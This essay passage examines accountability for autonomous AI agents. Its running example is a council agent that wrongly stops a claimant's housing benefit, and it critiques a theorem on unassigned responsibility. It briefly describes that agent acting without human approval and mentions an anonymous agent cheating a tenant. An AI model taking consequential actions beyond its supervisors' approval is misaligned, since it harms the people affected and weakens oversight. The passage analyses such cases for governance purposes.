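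The three conditions in the last row are the ones the council's agent would meet. They are good reasons not to make an AI system answer for what it did, but they do not rule out making a person or organisation answer for it. Nguyen and colleagues accept this too, since they suggest making people liable regardless of fault, or restricting where organisations use such systems. They count the condition above those three, a missing law, as partly beyond remedy because no applicable law exists within the present arrangement, but a parliament could pass one.

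The phrase "regardless of effort" therefore seems too strong. In ordinary speech, effort to hold someone to account includes writing a better contract or passing a law. If "effort" excludes everything that would change the arrangement, it is unsurprising that the remaining efforts fail.

The OpenClaw case shows how much accountability depends on procedure. The operator's anonymity made it impossible to demand an answer at first, but if it lasted only a little over a week, it merely delayed accountability. GitHub could perhaps have prevented the delay by requiring each AI agent to use a credential that a court could trace to its owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is more cautious about AI agents in general. It finds responsibility neither clearly attributable nor enforceable "under current designs", and its list of missing foundations includes verifiable identity and reliable authentication,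 both of which developers could build.

The 20 questions still help to identify which changes a system needs and which forums can act. When a company keeps its system secret, journalists may be unable to investigate further, but a regulator with the power to demand documents can. With OpenClaw's operator missing, the open-source community became the forum. It could discuss the agent's conduct but had nobody to ask why the agent was there.

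### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument that accountability is sometimes impossible. (Their "horizon" is a level of autonomy, unlike the one that Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe in supply chains.)

The theorem applies to a loop of people and AI agents in which each party influences the next, and the last influences the first. An official at Dana's council and the agent would have formed a loop of two if the official had reviewed each match the agent proposed and the agent had adjusted its later proposals in response.

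Tibebu and Shemtaga set out four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome. In the table, r is a party's share of the responsibility, c is the effect its action had on the outcome, and f is its foresight, the probability it could have assigned to the outcome when it acted. The small number t is the least share that counts as more than trivial.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
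| Attributability | Only a party whose action affected the outcome can be responsible for it | If r > 0, then c > 0 |
| Foreseeability | A party's share cannot exceed its foresight | r ≤ f |
| Non-vacuity | At least one party has more than a trivial share | r ≥ t for some party |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Sum of all r = 1 |

The argument also needs a measure of the AI agent's independence, called compound autonomy:

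a = executive autonomy × epistemic autonomy

Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Compound autonomy, a, is the product of the two, so values of 0.875 and 0.8 would give 0.7. In a loop with several AI agents, a is the lowest value among them.

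For a loop of n parties, the proof is short:

1. Take an outcome that only the parties in the loop can affect. By attributability, everyone else's share is zero.
2. According to a preliminary result, or lemma, each party's foresight is at most 1 − a, because predicting the outcome means predicting an agent that is partly unpredictable.
3. By foreseeability, each share is therefore at most 1 − a, and all n shares together are at most n(1 − a).
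4. By completeness, the shares add up to 1. This is possible only if n(1 − a) is at least 1, which means that a is at most 1 − 1/n.

Above that threshold, a fraction 1 − n(1 − a) of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

With two parties, the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the agent's compound autonomy is 0.7, the official and the agent can each bear a share of at most 0.3, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. The model allows an AI agent to hold a share, so the gap is larger if software cannot answer for anything. In that case, a person is accountable for only the official's 0.3.

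The threshold rises with the number of parties in the loop, to about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. At an autonomy of 0.7, four parties could bear up to 1.2 between them, so the gap would disappear. This is the reverse of the problem of many hands, since adding people makes it easier to assign all the responsibility.

The theorem applies only if there is a loop. The real agent in Dana's case stopped her benefit without asking anyone, so there was no loop between it and an official. The waiver that left her unprotected also puts her case outside the theorem.

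Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented examples, and none reaches the range where accountability is impossible. A hospital system has a compound autonomy of 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of about 0.67, and the third example has no loop. They then raise the trading system's autonomy to 0.7, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They also simulated 3,000 random systems, all of which behaved as the formula predicted. They note that the simulation tests whether the model is consistent, not whether real systems resemble it.

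### Problems with the theorem

The foreseeability axiom is the easiest to reject. Courts already impose strict liability, which does not depend on foresight. Tibebu and Shemtaga could reply that having to pay is different from being to blame. But then the missing 0.4 would be a gap in blame, and Dana could still get all her money.

Courts also do not always divide liability into shares that add up to 1. They can hold two companies each liable for the whole of Dana's loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this kind of liability as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need.

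The axioms also seem to conflict when there is no AI and no loop. A caseworker in 1985 might compare paper files by hand and stop the wrong person's benefit once in every 500 decisions. If nobody else's action contributed to one of these mistakes, attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. But the caseworker could have given the mistake a probability of only 0.002 beforehand, so foreseeability limits the caseworker's share to 0.002. The other 0.998 is assigned to nobody.

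The axiom implies that people can hardly be responsible for an unlikely outcome, whereas under negligence law someone can be responsible for carelessly running a small risk of serious harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a fair division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1. They base this assumption on a legal test of causation, which an accident can meet even if it was unlikely.

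The lemma also seems to wrongly equate having little information about an agent with being unable to predict what it will do. If the agent proposes stopping 95 of every 100 benefits it reviews, and the official always agrees, the official can give a probability of 0.95 to the next benefit being stopped, even with no idea how the agent reasons. Yet if compound autonomy is 0.7, the lemma would cap the official's foresight at 0.3.

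The error seems to be that the main lemma leaves the outcome's ordinary probability out of its limit on foresight. In an appendix to the paper, the proof of a related result sets the limit at that probability plus an amount that depends on the party's information. For the official, that limit would be at least 0.95. Nothing in the lemma's longer proof justifies leaving out the ordinary probability. If the official's share can be as high as 0.95, the gap of 0.4 no longer follows.

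The first step of the proof is doubtful too. It requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. The argument in the appendix is that such an outcome always exists because outsiders' actions do not change how the parties in the loop behave. But the supplier decided that the agent would search by name and date of birth, which affected every match the official saw. The developer trained the model, and somebody at the council bought the system. It is hard to think of a harm from an AI system that no outsider's earlier decision could have changed. Once outsiders count as causes, they can bear some of the responsibility that the proof leaves unassigned.

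Even if the theorem is correct, there are ways to avoid the impossibility it describes. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an organisation can reduce its system's autonomy, relax the limits on individual shares of responsibility, or accept that some responsibility will remain unassigned. They also say that the impossibility disappears in traditions such as Ubuntu ethics, where a group can be responsible as a whole.

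### What procedure could still change

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no added transparency or auditing can close the gap while autonomy stays the same. Transparency can still help, though, because their model counts anything that makes an agent's beliefs easier to predict as a reduction in its autonomy. Suppose the supplier let the official see the agent's working before each decision, which most councils would call a transparency measure, and this lowered the agent's epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.5. Its compound autonomy would fall to 0.875 × 0.5, or about 0.44. The two parties could then bear up to 1.12 between them, enough to cover everything.

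A log read only after the decision would not help in this way, because the axiom concerns what a party could have foreseen when it acted. Logs of earlier decisions might help if they showed the official how often the agent confused people. So the lesson for procedure, if the theorem has one, is that people need some of the information before the agent acts.

Dana's appeal does not depend on dividing responsibility. The appeal body can require a full explanation from the council, and a regulator or court may be able to get another from the supplier. One organisation's answer does not reduce the other's duty to explain. An answer could still become impossible for simpler reasons, for instance if nobody had recorded the search, or if the supplier had closed and its staff had left. A better procedure before 3 March could have prevented some of these problems, but no later procedure could recover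 a record that nobody made.

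## Which condition comes first

Traceability seems to come before the other conditions, because nobody can go back and make a record that should have existed on 3 March. Whether it does come first matters to a council that can afford only one improvement. The answer depends on what "foundational" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of "foundational"

A condition is logically necessary if nothing counts as accountability without it. On Bovens's definition, for example, a council that nobody may question is not accountable, however well it behaves. But several conditions can be necessary, as a fire needs both fuel and oxygen, so proving that one is necessary does not show that it comes first.

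A condition can also come first in time. The agent had to log its search at 02:14 on 3 March, long before Dana could appeal or anyone could repay her. A condition can also come first because it is the reason people care about the others. Dana would want the log for her appeal, and hardly anyone would want it for its own sake. Finally, a condition can come first because it is the hardest to replace, meaning that nothing else does its job well. This meaning is probably the most useful for a council deciding how to spend its money.

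Different conditions can come first under these meanings. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) compared the terms that governments and other bodies use in their guidelines on automated decisions. They concluded that transparency, which they take to include traceability, comes first in time. Yet they call accountability the key concept, because a duty to be transparent has little effect unless someone can hold an organisation to account for breaking it.

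### No trace, nobody to question

The argument for putting traceability first is short:

1. To hold anyone to account for Dana's lost benefit, a forum has to know whom to question and about what.
2. It can find this out only by tracing the loss back to whoever caused it.
3. So without a trace, the forum can hold nobody to account.

He and colleagues argue similarly that only attribution carries legal force. This is a good argument for a tenant cheated by an anonymous agent. In Dana's case the second premise is false, because the law already settles who must answer. The council owes housing benefit to everyone entitled to it, so the appeal body can demand a justification without knowing whether software, a caseworker or a power cut stopped the money. If the council also has to prove that its decision was right, a missing log would weaken its case and might let Dana win.

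But nobody would learn that the search ignored tax numbers, and the agent could do the same thing to someone else the next morning. Dana can get her money back without a trace of the agent's actions, but preventing a repeat without one is much harder.

### A right to challenge

Supporters of contestability can reply that records are of little use to people who are not allowed to question them:

1. A record restrains an organisation only if someone can use it against the organisation.
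2. A right to challenge decisions lets people do this.
3. The same right leads organisations to keep records, since they may have to defend what they decided.
4. Records do not create a right to challenge anything.
5. So contestability gives traceability its point and can also produce it, while traceability does neither for contestability.

If nobody but the council could read its log, the log would be a surveillance tool, because it would help the council watch Dana and the stranger in file B and neither of them could object.

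In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2002) explains how a right to challenge can matter even when nobody uses it. He compares citizens to a newspaper editor, who has three kinds of control over the paper's writers. The editor has virtual control when an article runs unchanged but the editor could have stopped it, inhibitory control when writers expect objections and tone down their copy, and interventional control when the editor rejects or rewrites a piece. If claimants could appeal easily, the head of benefits might have kept the check on matched records to avoid a flood of appeals. Dana would then have benefited from the right to appeal without ever hearing about it.

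*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on Pettit's work and describes contestation as "the mechanism by which reasons bind". It recommends guaranteeing reviewers access to the record, including material about the whole system when they need it. It also recommends short deadlines, no rule that silence means refusal, and a public register of appeals and the rule changes that followed. With such a register, Dana's neighbour could find out that the council had already lost a case about matched records.

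The third premise is the weak one. An appeal on 20 March may persuade the council to keep better logs in future, but it cannot produce a log for 3 March. The prospect of appeals might even discourage an organisation from keeping logs, because they can contain evidence against it. An organisation has a clear reason to keep a log only if a missing log counts against it.

Pettit lists three preconditions for contestation: a stock of reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, openness about what the government is doing and why, and trust that the forums are impartial. He suggests requiring officials to put their reasons on record as a way of making contestation possible. So even on Pettit's account, contestability depends on something like traceability.

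### What the answer changes

Dana could have a perfect log and a sympathetic hearing and still be unable to pay her rent. The argument for reparability starts there:

1. People hold an organisation to account in order to change something, either for the person it wronged or for the next one.
2. Records, hearings and explanations change nothing by themselves.
3. So the other conditions matter only because they can lead to repair.

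Research on hospital patients casts doubt on the second premise. *Complaints handling in hospitals* reports earlier studies in which many patients who complained wanted an explanation or a detailed account of what had happened. Half wanted an apology, and fewer than 10% sought money. For a patient who wants to know why an operation went wrong, getting an explanation is itself a change.

New Zealand gives a clearer view of what injured patients want because it separates claims for money from complaints that seek only accountability. Patients can seek money from a public body that pays regardless of fault, or they can complain to a commissioner. According to the Commonwealth Fund, which supported a study of both groups, patients wanted communication, correction, restoration or sanction. Among those seeking something other than money, the most common wish was for corrective measures.

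This evidence partly supports reparability, since preventing a repeat is one form of repair. But it comes from people who chose to complain when they could have claimed money elsewhere. *Complaints handling in hospitals* notes that two thirds of patients who had sued their doctors did want compensation. Dana, who has no income to cover her rent, would presumably want the money first and the explanation soon afterwards. Repair seems to be the main reason for wanting the other conditions, but not the only one.

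### Who is still there to answer

Continuity has the simplest argument:

1. Only whoever did something can answer for it.
2. They can answer only if they still exist when somebody asks.
3. So without continuity nobody can answer, whatever the records show and whatever the forum can order.

Organisations regularly answer for what other organisations did, even though the first premise sounds like common sense about people and Locke's account of persons supports it. If Dana's council merged with its neighbour in June, the new council would normally take over the old one's debts and files. It could recognise the appeal body's authority, as Novelli and colleagues require of an actor, and explain the decision about as well as the old council could.

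So the actor does not have to survive, as long as someone takes over the duty to answer and has enough information to do it. Continuity in this weaker sense is probably necessary, but it achieves very little alone, because a council could last two hundred years with every file intact and never reply to a letter.

### Taking the conditions away one at a time

One way to test these arguments is to suppose that Dana's case met all four conditions, then remove each in turn.

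Without traceability, entry 88,412 would not exist. Dana could still appeal, and if the council had to prove that she started a job, it would fail and she would get her 3,600. But the supplier would not know what to fix.

Without contestability, the log is complete and the council has money set aside for mistakes, but Dana cannot make anyone look at her file. An auditor who checks one in every 50 stopped benefits would have a 2% chance of picking hers. The council might do better by searching the log for mismatched tax numbers and repaying everyone it finds, but it would first have to suspect the problem.

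Without reparability, Dana can win her appeal and the appeal body can publish a clear account of what went wrong, but it cannot order a payment or a change to the search. The council might act anyway out of embarrassment. If it doesn't, Dana gets only confirmation that she was right.

Without continuity, the council has deleted the log and the supplier has closed by September. Dana still has her evidence if the council sent her a copy of the entry with its first letter. If the appeal body had heard her case in two weeks, the log and the supplier would only have had to last until the end of March.

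The table shows how far each condition could make up for another in Dana's case.

| Missing condition | Traceability as a substitute | Contestability as a substitute | Reparability as a substitute | Continuity as a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traceability** | – | Partly: the council loses if it has to prove its case and cannot | Partly: a fund could pay her without knowing what went wrong | Partly: staff may remember, and someone could test the old model |
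| **Contestability** | Partly: an auditor might find the error | – | Partly: the council could refund errors it already knows about | No |
| **Reparability** | Rarely: a published log might shame the council into paying | Partly: so might a ruling in her favour | – | No |
| **Continuity** | Partly: copies held elsewhere survive | Partly: a quick appeal needs less to last | Partly: insurance could pay after the supplier closes | – |

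Reparability looks hardest to replace, because the other conditions can at most put pressure on the council to pay. But it is also the easiest to add later. Ten years after Robodebt began, Australia could still agree to pay the scheme's victims more, but it could not have recreated the payment records if nobody had kept them.

The most urgent condition depends on the date. Before the council switches on its agent, it should set up the log and make sure the log will last, because it cannot do either afterwards. In April, when Dana's rent is overdue, the power to order a payment matters more than anything the log could add.

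These results depend on the case. Dana is dealing with a solvent council that is already legally required to pay her. The tenant cheated by an anonymous agent has nobody to challenge, so a right to challenge cannot make up for a missing trace.

### A scheme that pays without finding a culprit

If repair can work without finding anyone at fault, traceability may matter less than it seems. No-fault compensation schemes for vaccine injuries provide a real-world test of this. *Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries* (Mungwira, Guillard and colleagues, 2020) reports that 25 jurisdictions had such schemes in 2018.

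The American scheme grew out of lawsuits in the 1980s over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability*, some manufacturers stopped making it, which led to rationing and steep price rises. Congress created the scheme in 1986 to limit manufacturers' liability while still compensating people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains how it works:

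1. The injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who answers in place of the manufacturer.
2. A special master, an officer of a federal court, decides the case. The person has to show that the vaccine probably caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.
3. An official table lists injuries known to be associated with each vaccine and how soon they appear. If the person's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the person needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.
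4. A fund pays the award. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose.
5. Either side can appeal. A person who rejects the judgment can usually sue the manufacturer instead, though the law rules out some claims, such as those for unavoidable side effects.

By August 2026 the scheme had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 of them, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the part of the health department that reviews the medical records. Petitioners had received about $5 billion and their lawyers about $650 million. Roughly 60% of compensation came through settlements in which the department had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. So the scheme often pays without establishing what caused the injury or who was at fault.

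It still needs a trace of some kind. For petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, HRSA reports results by vaccine. Petitioners who listed a flu vaccine first received compensation in 8,289 of 9,675 decided cases, or 86%. Another 605 petitions are listed as "unspecified" because they contained too little information for an initial assessment, and only 8 of those succeeded. Five of the 8 were settlements in which the special masters' decisions later identified the vaccines. The gap is very large, although some of the other 597 petitions may have been weak for other reasons, and HRSA counts withdrawn petitions as dismissals.

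A sister scheme covers Covid vaccines and other emergency measures, and requires stronger evidence. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June the scheme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, fewer than 2%. Of the 7,855 it refused, 3,081 lacked medical records and 2,673 missed the one-year deadline. Nearly three quarters of the refusals therefore came before anyone ruled on whether the claimants had proved their injury.

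These schemes show that repair doesn't require the part of traceability that identifies who was careless. The injured person still has to connect the injury to a product and a date. Congress seems to have seen the need for other records too. Rizek (2025) notes in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* that the 1986 Act also required a national system for reporting harmful reactions. That system can help to reveal patterns that no single petition would.

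The American scheme also relies on the other two conditions. People can challenge a refusal, and a government department and a tax-financed fund will probably outlast any particular manufacturer. But the scheme is not especially quick. Petitions take two to three years on average, and the law allows only eight special masters for a backlog that exceeded 3,400 cases in September 2025.

A similar fund could have helped Dana. Councils might pay a small levy on every decision an AI agent made about benefits. The fund's table might list any decision that relied on a record with a different tax number as a presumed error. Dana could then get her money without proving who was to blame for the search or the waiver.

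Dana would not get an explanation from the people responsible. In the vaccine scheme, the Secretary responds to the petition, so the manufacturer may never have to justify anything to the injured person. A careful council would also pay the same levy per decision as a careless one, so the levy would give neither much reason to check its matches. A fund like this could pay Dana quickly, but it would do little to hold anyone to account, so she would still need her appeal.

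### A rival list of three

Xia and colleagues divide accountability into three "facets" rather than four conditions: responsibility, auditability and redressability. Responsibility determines who is accountable to whom, and requires those people to have the knowledge their role demands. Auditability means that someone can use evidence to check decisions against set criteria. Redressability corresponds to reparability.

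This list has the clear advantage of putting the assignment of roles first. If the council had named an official to answer for the agent before switching it on, and made sure the official understood the search, somebody might have noticed the problem with tax numbers in January. Traceability, defined as the ability to link an outcome to people afterwards, allows roles to go unassigned until something goes wrong.

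But the list doesn't treat contestability as a separate facet. Xia and colleagues mention that transparency makes it possible to contest decisions, but they don't specify who may do so or before whom. An auditor could find the council's paperwork in order even if Dana had no right of appeal. Continuity is not a facet either. The council could assign every role, pass an audit in February and set up a compensation fund, then lose the evidence when the model changed in April.

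Xia and colleagues reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other sources, but they chose their three facets before they began sorting the material, and only the subdivisions emerged from it. The review shows that accountability practices can fit under those three headings, but it did not test whether another set, such as the four conditions, would fit them better.

### Conditions that only work together

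Some people would refuse to rank the conditions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a second look, which needs an impartial forum, access to the record and a remedy that works, so this single principle combines three of the four conditions. Pettit (2024) likewise treats contestation as one of three kinds of control that citizens have over government, along with disciplinary control, which constrains officials from within, and selectional control.

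A simple calculation shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a council keeps a usable record of 90% of its wrong decisions. Of the people affected, 20% appeal. The appeal body orders full repayment in 80% of those cases, and in 95% of them the evidence and the money are still there when needed. If each step depends on the one before, the share of wronged people who get full repayment is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 14%

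Perfect records would raise this only to about 15%, while doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to 27%. On this view, the council should stop asking which condition is foundational and improve whichever is weakest.

That is sensible advice, but multiplying the figures assumes that no condition can make up for another. The removal test suggests that they often can, even though they depend on each other. If the council searched its log and refunded everyone with a mismatched tax number, it would also repay people who never appealed, and the low rate of appeals would matter much less.

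### Power before procedure

A more serious challenge is that power comes before all four conditions. Pettit works in the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. If a council paid Dana on time for twenty years out of kindness, but she could do nothing if it stopped, on the republican view she was never secure. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI may impose a new kind of domination, which calls for a new application of republican ideas.

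Pettit quotes John Trenchard, an eighteenth-century English radical, who thought people were free where magistrates followed rules the people had set, and slaves where magistrates chose their own. By that standard, a procedure that the powerful party designs for itself does very little to make people free. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* gives the example of the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. Such a body can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

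Dana's supplier could similarly offer claimants a generous complaints process, with a friendly reviewer and full access to the log, and withdraw it the following week. Dana's protection is a legal right that neither the supplier nor the council can take away, and she has it because other people had the political power to pass the law. In that sense, power does come before procedure in time, and it explains why procedure works.

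The order of the four conditions still matters, because a parliament willing to protect claimants has to decide whether to start with logs, appeals or compensation. Procedure can also give power to people who had little of it. The Idaho claimants, for example, got the state to agree to a new care-budget formula by arguing about fair procedure. But they needed a court that the state's health department did not control. If the department had written the appeal rules, appointed the judge and been free to abolish the court, the same argument would probably have failed.
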